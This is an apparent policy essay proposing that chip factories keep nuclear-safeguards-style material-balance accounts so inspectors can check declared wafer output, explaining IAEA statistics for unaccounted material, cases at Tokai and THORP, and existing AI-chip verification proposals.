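# Material-balance accounting for chip factories on the model of nuclear safeguards

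## Background: the proposal and how a chip plant uses materials

Material-balance accounting is a way of checking that nobody has secretly removed material from a plant. The operator declares how much came in, how much went out and how much is on hand, and inspectors measure the stock and compare it with these records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, uses the method at nuclear plants around the world. It calls the gap between the records and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". The two nearly always differ because no instrument is exact, so inspectors must judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain.

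The proposal is to keep material accounts like those used in nuclear safeguards for a fab, a factory that builds computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Inspectors would use the accounts for the fairly narrow purpose of checking whether the fab's use of materials matches the number of wafers it declares. A fab that made more wafers than it declared would need more blank silicon and more of the chemicals and gases used on every wafer. If inspectors knew how much of each material a wafer takes, they could estimate production from consumption.

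Suppose a fab declares 10,000 wafers for the month at two litres of some chemical each, which implies 20,000 litres, but the meters on its supply lines read 21,000. The extra 1,000 litres would be enough for 500 undeclared wafers. It could also mean that the process used 5 percent more per wafer than stated, somebody flushed a tank, or the meters read high. Whether inspectors can tell these apart depends on how steady the normal use per wafer is and how accurate the meters are, and both differ a lot from one input to another.

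### How a fab turns materials into chips

The standard overview of the semiconductor supply chain, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET 2021), divides production into design, manufacturing, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. Manufacturing uses nearly all the materials, and its first steps happen before the fab. According to comments the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) sent to the US Treasury on tax rules, producers make very pure polysilicon, form it into large crystals, slice the crystals into wafers, polish them, and often grow another thin layer of silicon on top. Fabs generally buy these blank wafers from specialist firms. Advanced plants use wafers 300 millimetres across.

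The industry counts each blank wafer that enters production as a wafer start and measures a fab's size in wafer starts per month. The wafer then goes through a loop of steps many times, and each pass adds or shapes one layer of the chip.

1. *Deposition.* A machine lays a thin film on the wafer, usually by letting gases react at its surface. The film may be an insulator, a metal or more silicon.
2. *Resist coating.* Another machine drops photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the wafer and spins it. The liquid spreads into an even film and most of it flies off the edge.
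3. *Exposure.* A lithography machine projects the pattern of a photomask, the plate that carries the design of one layer, onto the resist. In the newest machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the light bounces off the mask instead of passing through it. A liquid developer then washes away part of the resist and leaves the pattern standing.
4. *Etching.* Reactive gases or acids eat into the film wherever the resist no longer covers it.
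5. *Cleaning.* The fab strips off the remaining resist and washes the wafer, often several times, with chemicals and very pure water.

Some trips round the loop include other steps. In ion implantation, a machine fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In polishing, a pad and an abrasive slurry grind the surface flat before the next layer. The early trips build the transistors, and the later ones build the copper wiring above them. An advanced logic chip (a processor, as opposed to a memory chip) goes through lithography several dozen times and spends about three months in the fab.

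That delay matters for the accounting. If a fab starts 30,000 wafers a month and each takes three months (both figures are assumed for illustration), about 90,000 unfinished wafers, called work in process, are inside the building at any moment. This month's chemicals therefore don't correspond to this month's finished wafers, since most of them went onto wafers that will be finished later. Wafers that break or fail a check partway through also complicate the accounting, because they have already used some of their inputs. Every fab also runs monitor wafers, which it uses to test and condition its machines and never sells.

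After the last layer, testers touch fine probes to each chip on the wafer to find the ones that work. A saw cuts the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts the good chips on a base with electrical connections. The packaging plant is often at a different site and sometimes belongs to a different company. Chips for AI get a more elaborate package that puts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory from other fabs.

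Very little of the material a fab buys leaves in its products. The finished chips contain silicon from the wafer, deposited films, wiring and implanted atoms, but the fab uses more of these materials than the chips keep. Before packaging, a machine usually grinds away much of the wafer's thickness from the back. Only part of a deposition gas becomes film on the wafer, some of it coats the walls of the machine, and polishing removes surplus metal. All the photoresist becomes waste, first when it is flung off the spinning wafer and later when it is stripped. The developer, acids, solvents, slurry, rinse water and most of the etching gas also leave as waste, through drains, waste tanks and exhaust treatment.

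The main difference between a fab and a nuclear plant is that inspectors can't tell from a finished chip how much of an input, such as resist, the fab used to make it. Plutonium that enters a reprocessing plant is still plutonium when it comes out, and inspectors can look for it in the product, the waste and the pipes. For most of a fab's inputs, the accounts have to rely on a declared consumption ratio, the amount the fab says it uses per wafer, and the check is only as accurate as that ratio. Blank wafers are the exception, since each blank becomes one patterned wafer and inspectors can count both.

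The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* (2022) distinguishes materials such as photoresist and wafers, which are consumed in production, from tools such as lithography equipment, which are durable. A mask prints the same pattern on thousands of wafers, and a lithography machine works for years. Counting masks and machines therefore gives an upper limit on what a fab could make, but not the number of wafers it made in a given month.

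According to The National Interest's *Critical Materials Can Make or Break America's Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a leading-edge logic chip needs more than three hundred materials, and for many of them, in the industry association's view, no known alternative does the same job. Inspectors would need to track only a handful, chosen because every wafer needs them, a fab cannot easily replace them, and it uses them in steady amounts. It would also help if the materials spoil, since that would limit how long a fab could cheat by drawing on a hidden stockpile built before the accounts opened. Many fab materials have a limited shelf life, as CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* notes when it discusses stockpiling as a policy.

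### Why anyone would want the accounts

People who want governments to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems tend to focus on controlling chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and computation can be counted. Many such schemes include a register of chips. Ansari describes a register that would track each chip from fabrication to destruction, and compares it to nuclear material accountancy.

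Inspectors then check the register against the chips themselves. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how this would work for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US office that administers export controls. Inspectors would visit a data centre and compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with what its owner reported. Inspectors can be misled on such visits. The paper cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and recounts that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. It also notes that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there.

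Fab accounts would help meet that last condition. A register lists only the chips that fabs have declared. If a fab makes a batch off the books, those chips will have no entry, however accurately the register tracks declared chips after they leave the fab. No inspector at a data centre will notice that they are missing.

Outsiders have only rough figures for what fabs produce. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates of chips already sold from the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. For the plants themselves, OECD analysts drew on three datasets, warned that the data are not fully complete or accurate,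 and filled gaps with desk research.

Official records can also draw a fab's boundary in the wrong place. Two fabs of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, are joined by a bridge with an automated track that can carry wafers between them. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* argues that they operate as one fab, yet US regulators treated them as separate and had put only one on the trade blacklist. A material account covering only one building could balance even if wafers went next door for their most sensitive steps.

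One objection to the proposal is that a state set on cheating would build a secret fab rather than misuse a declared one, and material accounting covers only declared fabs. Nuclear history gives this objection some support. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

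For chips the objection looks weaker, at least for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a fab is too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for some years, but say it will change if the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls far enough that older, simpler fabs are enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) says governments should work to keep production this concentrated, partly because it leaves them fewer facilities to monitor. If secret fabs cannot make these chips, most undeclared chips would have to come from declared fabs, which is the case material accounts address.

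### What existing proposals ask of fabs

Baker comes closest to proposing input accounting. In an appendix to the 2023 study, Baker considers ways a state might cheat on a hypothetical treaty requiring states to report all their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. A state could, for example, declare its machines truthfully but under-report their output. To counter this, Baker would install instruments on the machines or their power supply to log production, watch the fab's procurement for undeclared purchases of chip-making materials, and station monitors at the gates to look for undeclared shipments of chips.

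The procurement check is nearly the method described here, but it looks for purchases that are missing from the declaration. A fab that declared every purchase honestly and lied only about its wafers would pass. Catching that fab requires a consumption ratio, to test whether the declared purchases are too large for the declared output. Baker doesn't take that step and didn't set out to. The appendix is meant to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and Baker says explicitly that it is not a policy suggestion. Baker judges that one combination of measures, which includes the instruments on machines, could probably detect each attempted violation at least 90 percent of the time, but doesn't base that figure on an instrument error or a size of diversion. The aim is to catch "many" undeclared chips, and the appendix doesn't specify how many.

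The fullest treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) includes a draft treaty whose Article VI covers chip production. A technical body set up by the treaty would coordinate monitoring of AI chip plants and of "key inputs to chip production", so that every new chip is tracked immediately and nobody builds up an unmonitored supply chain. Where tracking isn't feasible, production would stop until it is. The treaty's governing council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

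A cap like that needs a trustworthy count of production, but the draft article leaves the monitoring methods, and even the definition of an AI chip, to an annex that nobody has yet written. In their notes, Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors at a plant's gates weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. They concede that chips are harder to monitor because one cannot tell a chip's function from the outside. They suggest starting with the fabs that make memory and processors, the later packaging and assembly steps, and "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". EUV machines are the only input they name, and these are durable tools. Tracking where they go would help against secret fabs but would do little to establish how many wafers a declared fab ran last quarter.

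Scher and Thiergart's earlier catalogue of verification measures has an entry for physical inspections of fabs. Inspectors would use site visits, cameras and employee interviews to check that a plant has the capacity it claims, puts the agreed safeguards into its chips and does no unauthorized production or distribution. A note under the entry reads "Includes inventory audits" but does not specify which inventory. It might mean finished chips, unfinished wafers or drums of chemicals, which would require very different audits.

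Other proposals discuss the subject more briefly. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, would have inspectors determine how many chips a fab makes and of what kind, and examine samples midway through production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on material inputs, such as silicon wafers, and separately lists inspections to verify that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips. It does not connect the two, though tracking wafers would be an obvious way to verify the maximum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also proposes monitoring the world's chip production, but to see whether chip designs are improving rather than how many chips are made.

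In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals measure by measure. Six would track chip production in some way, and three would inspect fabs: those of Wasil and colleagues, of Scher and Thiergart, and of a group led by Ben Harack at Oxford. These counts are approximate, because the comparison doesn't mark the November 2025 draft as including fab inspections, although the draft's Article VI would plainly monitor fabs. The comparison also has no entry for the materials a fab consumes, which seems more significant. The closest measure it lists is export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the details of production tracking to future work and to the proposals they cite.

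None of these works gives a ratio between any input and the number of wafers, an uncertainty for any measurement at a fab, or the smallest diversion that its monitoring would detect. No other published scheme appears to either, probably because the people who write treaty proposals do not have the figures, which fabs mostly keep private. *No Permits, No Fabs* urged the US government to quantify demand for key material inputs, which suggests that good public numbers did not already exist.

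The omission is still odd, given how much these proposals borrow from the IAEA. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using its tamper-evident cameras at data centres, along with its practice of checking a building against its declared design. Wasil and colleagues draw on its seals, and Ansari on its accountancy, as a model for registering chips. Nobody has adopted the measured balance of materials, with its stated errors, that the IAEA relies on inside nuclear plants.

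## How nuclear material accounting works and how much it can miss

Nuclear accounting starts by drawing a boundary around a space that the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) calls a material balance area. The area can be a whole plant or part of one, as long as people can determine how much nuclear material is in every transfer across the boundary and, when necessary, how much is inside. Inspectors consider accuracy when they choose the area's size, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material it handles. They also look for places to put the boundary where seals and cameras can help show that nothing crosses without being measured. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, and chipmakers would probably want the same.

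Each area has key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. A reprocessing plant, for example, dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates the plutonium from the uranium and the radioactive waste. Its first key measurement point might be the tank that receives the dissolved fuel. Others would be the cans of finished plutonium oxide, the waste containers and the stores.

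### The balance and its four terms

The operator records everything that changes the amount of material in the area, including receipts, shipments, waste and radioactive decay (one form of plutonium loses half its atoms in about 14 years). Starting from the last measured stock and applying these changes gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator measures everything on hand. This is the physical inventory, and IAEA inspectors check it with measurements of their own. Two successive physical inventories mark the start and end of a balance period. The material unaccounted for over that period, or MUF, is

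MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where

- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period,
- X is the sum of all increases, such as receipts,
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments and measured waste,
- PE is the physical inventory at the end.

The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive MUF means the operator found less material than the records imply, and a negative one means the operator found more.

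Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant begins a period with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 640 kg, and sends out 655 kg as product and waste. The book inventory is 105 kg. If the operator measures 101 kg at the end, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg.

The sum is informative only if each term comes from its own measurement. An operator who entered whatever waste figure balanced the account, instead of measuring the waste, would report a MUF of zero every time, even if somebody had carried plutonium out of the building. A fab that calculated its consumption ratio from its own total purchases would have the same problem.

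### Counting items and measuring bulk material

How much to worry about those 4 kg depends on the form of the material. The IAEA distinguishes material in item form, meaning units that can be identified individually, such as fuel assemblies or sealed drums, from bulk material, such as liquids, gases and powders. Most reactors and fuel stores hold only items. Reprocessing, enrichment, conversion and fuel fabrication plants handle bulk material, although parts of these plants may hold only items.

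In an item area MUF should be zero. If the records list 200 containers and inspectors count 199, either somebody has made a mistake or a container is missing, and no instrument error can explain it. The remaining question is whether the containers still hold what their labels claim, and inspectors can answer it by opening or measuring a sample. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

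rounded up, where N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing the diversion that the inspectors will accept, and D is the number of items a diverter would have to tamper with to get the amount of concern. Take a store of 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each (again invented). Somebody who wants 8 kg must empty at least four of them. For a 90 percent chance of picking at least one empty container, β is 0.1 and the inspectors must check 88.

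The diverter could instead take a little from every container. Removing 40 grams from each of the 200 also yields 8 kg. Any container the inspectors pick will then be short, so they can sample very few, but they must detect that 2 percent of the contents is missing. The formula assumes that they measure without error, which is reasonable for an empty drum but much less so for one that is 2 percent light. The IAEA therefore divides a sample among several methods, some quick and crude and others slow and precise.

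Nobody expects MUF to be zero in a bulk area, because measurements have errors and some material stays in the equipment. The IAEA calls this material hold-up. It collects in pipes, filters and the corners of process vessels, and operators mostly estimate it from models, which are less certain than ordinary accounting measurements.

Inspectors therefore compare MUF with its standard deviation, sigma MUF, the typical size of the gap that measurement error alone would produce. They calculate it by combining the errors of the four terms. In the example above, suppose each inventory measurement has an error of 1 percent and the totals for receipts and shipments each have an error of 0.5 percent. The four errors are then about 1.2, 3.2, 3.3 and 1.0 kg. If they are independent, sigma MUF is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 4.8 kg. A MUF of 4 kg is less than one sigma, so measurement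 error could easily explain it.

The error on a total depends heavily on whether the individual errors are independent. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value and tend to cancel over many measurements. Systematic errors stay the same from one measurement to the next, as when a scale always reads slightly high. If a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium in 100 equal batches, each with a random error of 1 percent, the error on the total is only about 8 kg. If the 1 percent is systematic, the error on the total is 80 kg, and more weighings on the same scale won't reduce it. Operators can correct part of a systematic error by measuring standards of known value, but some unknown bias always remains.

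### Significant quantities and deadlines

The IAEA measures missing material against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for what a bomb-maker would lose in converting and machining the material, so the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

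Inspectors also have to find a loss soon enough for other governments to react. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a weapon, assuming it had already built and tested the necessary facilities. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days and pure plutonium compounds one to three weeks. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months.

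The detection goals follow roughly the same order. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, lists one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation. The IAEA may allow itself longer in a state that it has concluded has no undeclared nuclear activities.

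An annual balance can't meet a one-month goal. The IAEA therefore distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which somebody takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which somebody takes it in small amounts over a balance period. It uses interim inspections during the year to look for abrupt diversion, and the annual balance mainly to catch protracted diversion.

### The smallest loss a balance can detect

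Suppose MUF is normally distributed around the true loss, with standard deviation sigma. If nobody has taken anything, MUF has a mean of zero and exceeds 1.645 sigma 5 percent of the time. Inspectors who accept a 5 percent false-alarm rate should therefore raise the alarm whenever MUF exceeds 1.645 sigma.

Now suppose somebody has taken an amount M. MUF scatters around M instead of zero, and the inspectors miss the loss whenever measurement error happens to push MUF below the alarm line. For this to happen only 5 percent of the time, M must lie 1.645 sigma above the line. The smallest loss that inspectors detect with 95 percent probability is therefore

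M = (1.645 + 1.645) × sigma ≈ 3.29 × sigma

If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance once a year with an uncertainty of 1 percent, sigma is 80 kg. The alarm line is then at about 132 kg, and the smallest detectable loss is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Smaller thefts sometimes set off the alarm, but not often enough to be useful. A theft of 8 kg raises the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to about 6 percent. The chance is about 26 percent for a theft of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's estimate, and reaches 50 percent at 132 kg.

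The 1 percent in this example is the IAEA's expected figure for plutonium reprocessing. The table gives the expected uncertainty for each type of plant from the 2022 glossary. The two columns on the right are calculated with the 3.29 rule. The last column gives the amount of material per balance at which the smallest detectable loss equals one significant quantity. A plant that handles more than this between inventories can lose a significant quantity without inspectors being likely to notice. The calculation assumes low-enriched uranium at the uranium plants and plutonium in the scrap and waste stores.

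| Type of plant | Expected uncertainty (one sigma) | Smallest detectable loss, as a share of the material | Material per balance at which this is one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 0.7% | 11.4 t uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 1.0% | 7.6 t uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1.6% | 490 kg plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2.6% | 2.8 t uranium-235 |
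| Plutonium reprocessing | 1.0% | 3.3% | 240 kg plutonium |
| Scrap store | 4% | 13% | 61 kg plutonium |
| Waste store | 25% | 82% | 10 kg plutonium |

Plutonium plants do worse than uranium plants here because their measurements are less certain and a bomb needs much less plutonium than uranium. For waste, an uncertainty of 25 percent means that most of a store would have to go missing before the measurements alone could reliably show a loss. Fabs have no fixed significant quantity, but the 3.29 rule would apply to their accounts in the same way once somebody had estimated sigma.

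The rule assumes that the operator's records are honest and that the diverter hopes the loss will pass for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. An operator could also falsify the records by leaving the missing plutonium on the books, so that MUF looks normal. Only the inspectors' own measurements of the containers can reveal this, so the IAEA tests the differences between its results and the operator's. It also watches entries such as waste discards, which a dishonest operator can adjust to produce any MUF it likes.

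### Miller's critique

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made much the same calculation in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute in Washington. His example was the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisited the paper 15 years later. He reports that Miller used an uncertainty of 1 percent and annual inventories and arrived at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. By the 3.29 rule, this implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium a year, which explains why the figure is a little below the 263 kg above. A significant quantity is only about 0.1 percent of that throughput.

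The IAEA had been using the same formula. It called the result the expected accountancy capability, and it based a relaxed standard, the accountancy verification goal, on what the measurements at a given plant could detect. According to Lyman, the agency dropped this goal from its 1991 criteria. Some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suspects that it also hid "the embarrassingly poor capabilities of conventional material accountancy methods".

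The IAEA doesn't dispute the statistics. It acknowledges in its 2022 glossary that the probability of detecting a diversion into MUF is low when sigma is large, and that very large inventories and throughputs are among the causes. The disagreement is about how much the other parts of the system make up for this.

Lyman also wants inspectors to tolerate more false alarms. The 5 percent rate goes back to an IAEA advisory group in the 1970s. Lyman argues that since the attacks of September 2001 people have accepted more false alarms at airports in return for security, and should do the same at plutonium plants. But the smallest detectable loss depends far more on sigma than on the false-alarm rate. If inspectors at the 8-tonne plant accepted a false alarm in one year out of five, the smallest detectable loss would fall from 263 kg to about 199 kg, which is still 25 significant quantities. At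 a rate of 1 percent, which the glossary gives as an example, it would be about 318 kg.

James Lovett, a former IAEA official who had coordinated its research on reprocessing safeguards, gave a more hopeful view the same year at a meeting of the American Physical Society. He agreed that the safeguards then in use at reprocessing plants were not effective. But he thought they could be, because researchers had already overcome the major technical hurdles and most of the remaining problems were political. He partly blamed the IAEA and some of its members for continuing to insist that the existing system worked.

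### Better measurements and more frequent balances

Miller named three improvements that could change his conclusion: more accurate measurement in the chemical process area, weekly balances, and better measurement of plutonium in waste.

With better accuracy alone, detecting the loss of 8 kg from an annual throughput of 8 tonnes would require an uncertainty of about 0.03 percent, some 33 times smaller than the 1 percent the IAEA expects for reprocessing. Lyman saw little progress by 2005, and thought the best sign of this was that the expected uncertainty was still 1 percent. It was still 1 percent in 2022. This is weak evidence, though, because according to the glossary these values date from the 1970s, so they could have stayed the same while the instruments improved. The IAEA does regularly update its separate target values for individual measurements.

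Weekly balances appear able to detect much smaller losses. The 8-tonne plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium in a week, so a 1 percent uncertainty is about 1.5 kg and the smallest detectable loss is about 5 kg. That is less than a significant quantity, and Miller likewise found that weekly inventories would reveal an abrupt diversion of 8 kg.

But weekly testing creates more chances for a false alarm. If each test has a 5 percent chance of one, inspectors would expect two or three a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent for the whole year, they must set a higher alarm threshold for each weekly test. This raises the smallest detectable loss to about 7.3 kg, which is still just under 8 kg.

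A physical inventory at a large plant takes about a week, because the operator has to prepare, clean out the equipment, measure everything and resolve discrepancies. Doing this weekly would leave no time for production. Near-real-time accountancy allows frequent checks while the plant runs. The operator keeps detailed records of the stock and its movements, gives them to the IAEA almost immediately, and estimates what is inside the running equipment instead of emptying it. The operator also states the uncertainty of each estimate.

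These estimates limit how small a loss the method can detect. Suppose the equipment holds 300 kg of plutonium and the operator can estimate this to 1 percent, which is probably optimistic for material inside running machinery. The errors at the start and end of the week are then 3 kg each. Combined with the 1.5 kg error from the week's throughput, they give a sigma of about 4.5 kg, which raises the smallest detectable loss to about 15 kg. If the estimates were wrong by the same amount each week, the errors would cancel when one inventory is subtracted from the other, and a smaller loss could be detected. Operators can't count on this because the amount of material stuck to the equipment changes.

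Weekly balances are also less effective against slow theft. Someone who takes 8 kg over a year needs only about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly sigma even if the equipment inventories are perfect, so no single balance will show the loss. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, and the IAEA does track a cumulative MUF over several periods. If all the weekly errors are random, sigma for the year's total is about 11 kg and the smallest detectable loss is about 36 kg, a seventh of the figure for a single annual balance. If the errors are all systematic, sigma is the same 80 kg as for the annual balance, and weekly balances offer no improvement. Real plants fall somewhere in between.

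Sequential tests use the weekly results as they arrive. In a common version, the inspector adds each new MUF to a running total, subtracts a small allowance, and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, so that chance gains early in the year can't hide a later loss. An alarm goes off when the total passes a preset limit. The test can catch a steady, moderate loss months before the annual inventory would, but it can't distinguish such a loss from a scale that has started to read wrong. A loss of 8 kg spread over a year would still have a good chance of going undetected. Even with purely random errors, a test of the year's total would catch it only about 18 percent of the time.

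### Seals, cameras and unannounced visits

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA uses accountancy as its basic measure, with containment and surveillance as important complements. In practice, these complements are mostly seals and cameras. If inspectors measure a container, seal it, and later find the seal intact, they don't have to measure it again. At reactors that run for 18 months without refuelling, they rely on the seal on the core until the operator next opens it, and then verify the fuel.

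Seals and cameras make some ways of removing material harder, which gives inspectors a reason to believe that an unexplained 100 kg is measurement error, but they don't reduce sigma. They work best for items in a store. In a bulk plant, material moves constantly through pipes and tanks, and inspectors have many more possible exits to watch. The IAEA lists tampering with its seals and cameras among the ways a state could conceal a diversion.

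Enrichment plants pose a different problem, because an operator could bring in undeclared uranium and enrich it to weapons grade while the accounts for the declared uranium still balanced. Six countries worked on this with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, between 1981 and 1983. David Swindle, a former technical adviser to the project, described the outcome at the American Physical Society session where Lovett spoke. The participants decided that detecting production of highly enriched uranium mattered more than detecting theft of low-enriched uranium. For plants up to a certain size, they agreed that inspectors would make four to twelve unannounced visits a year to the centrifuge halls, and that the operator would have two hours to let them in. The inspectors would look for changes in the pipework and take radiation readings from the pipes.

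These visits don't depend on a material balance, and the 2022 glossary still includes them among the IAEA's inspections. They were introduced slowly. Britain's Capenhurst plant received the measuring equipment only in January 1990, seven years after the agreement, and Swindle reported that the Dutch and German operators and governments were still "investigating the technique".

These measures were supposed to be combined at the Rokkasho plant. Its safeguards had been in development since the early 1990s, and Lyman wrote in 2005, during start-up testing, that they should count as the state of the art. But he had seen no report claiming that the IAEA could meet its detection goals there. The system's designers attributed their success mainly to "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, Japan and the operator, and inspectors would get the least cooperation from a country that was cheating.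 To save money, the IAEA also shared an analytical laboratory with the operator it was checking, which Lyman pointed out creates opportunities for tampering.

Nine years later, the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) announced a study which concluded that the agency still could not confidently detect in time the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants.

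### Plutonium stuck in the equipment at Tokai

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, makes reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operator, the state corporation PNC, noticed that an unusually large amount of powder was collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. PNC and Los Alamos National Laboratory built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but its readings had an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent.

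By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Most likely all of it was in the gloveboxes, and the instrument was the only way to check without taking them apart. But a 15 percent error on 69 kg is about 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. Lyman recounts that the IAEA could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that somebody had taken 8 kg or more. It asked PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, recover the powder and analyse it chemically, but PNC refused.

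The dispute went on until the Nuclear Control Institute made it public in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut the plant, clean out the old gloveboxes and install new ones, for 100 million dollars. In November 1996 it announced that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg. Nobody found evidence of a diversion, but recovering the material took more than two years after the public disclosure, and the detection goal was one month. The remaining MUF could still have been larger than a significant quantity.

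Tokai also had scrap that was hard to measure. It had built up over decades of research and production and contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Much of it was so impure that the available instrument could be wrong by 10 to 50 percent, compared with the 4 percent the IAEA expects for scrap. With a 10 percent error, the smallest detectable loss from 150 kg would be about 49 kg, or six significant quantities.

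In January 2003 Japan acknowledged a separate discrepancy at the reprocessing plant on the same site. Since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the estimates for the spent fuel sent to it, nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium it had processed. A few months later Japan reduced the gap to 59 kg by attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay. Lyman doubted that anybody could know these amounts so precisely. The remaining 59 kg is a little under 1 percent of the total, about the uncertainty the IAEA expects, but it is more than seven significant quantities.

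### The leak at THORP

For most large MUFs, it remains unclear whether any material was missing. The leak at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, is a more useful test because plutonium really had escaped. A pipe had failed that fed one of the plant's two accountancy tanks, where the operator first measured the dissolved fuel. By the time anyone noticed, 83.4 cubic metres of solution had leaked out, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium (nearly 24 significant quantities).

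The loss went unnoticed for about eight months. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department found an anomaly in the shipper/receiver difference, the gap between the plutonium the fuel's sender had declared and the amount the plant measured on arrival. Staff confirmed the leak a month later, and the public learned of it on 9 May. On average, about three significant quantities a month had been escaping. Euratom, which was responsible for safeguards there, was supposed to detect the loss of one within a month.

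The accounting staff did find the leak from the accounts, at a time when several of the plant's safety indicators were not working and no one in the control room had noticed anything wrong. Lyman, who is otherwise scathing about the episode, gives the staff credit for this.

British Nuclear Fuels, which operated THORP, and Euratom officials had claimed in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was "fully operational" at the plant. In its review of the leak, the company wrote that its accounting system provided overall balances and was not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman found no sign that Euratom, which had its own access to process data and ran its own statistical tests, had noticed the leak any earlier. More frequent balances therefore have to be judged by how an operator runs them in practice.

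The position of the leak probably made it harder to find. Solution that escaped on its way to the accountancy tank was never measured as a receipt, so the balance for the rest of the process could close without it. Only a comparison with the sender's figure could show the loss, and that figure was itself an estimate. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly, so operators estimate the amount largely from how much power the reactor produced.

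## How many wafers a significant diversion would take

The IAEA can set a significant quantity for plutonium because a bomb needs a fairly well-known amount of it. Nobody knows how many chips it takes to train a dangerous AI system, and the number changes as training methods improve. The number of diverted chips that accounting must be able to detect therefore has to be based on a treaty's limit on computing and on how many hidden chips other inspections would miss. Converting that number to wafers is mostly arithmetic.

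### Choosing an amount

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 accelerator. Scher and colleagues define it in their draft treaty as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many chips and partly because training on so few is slow. They calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run.

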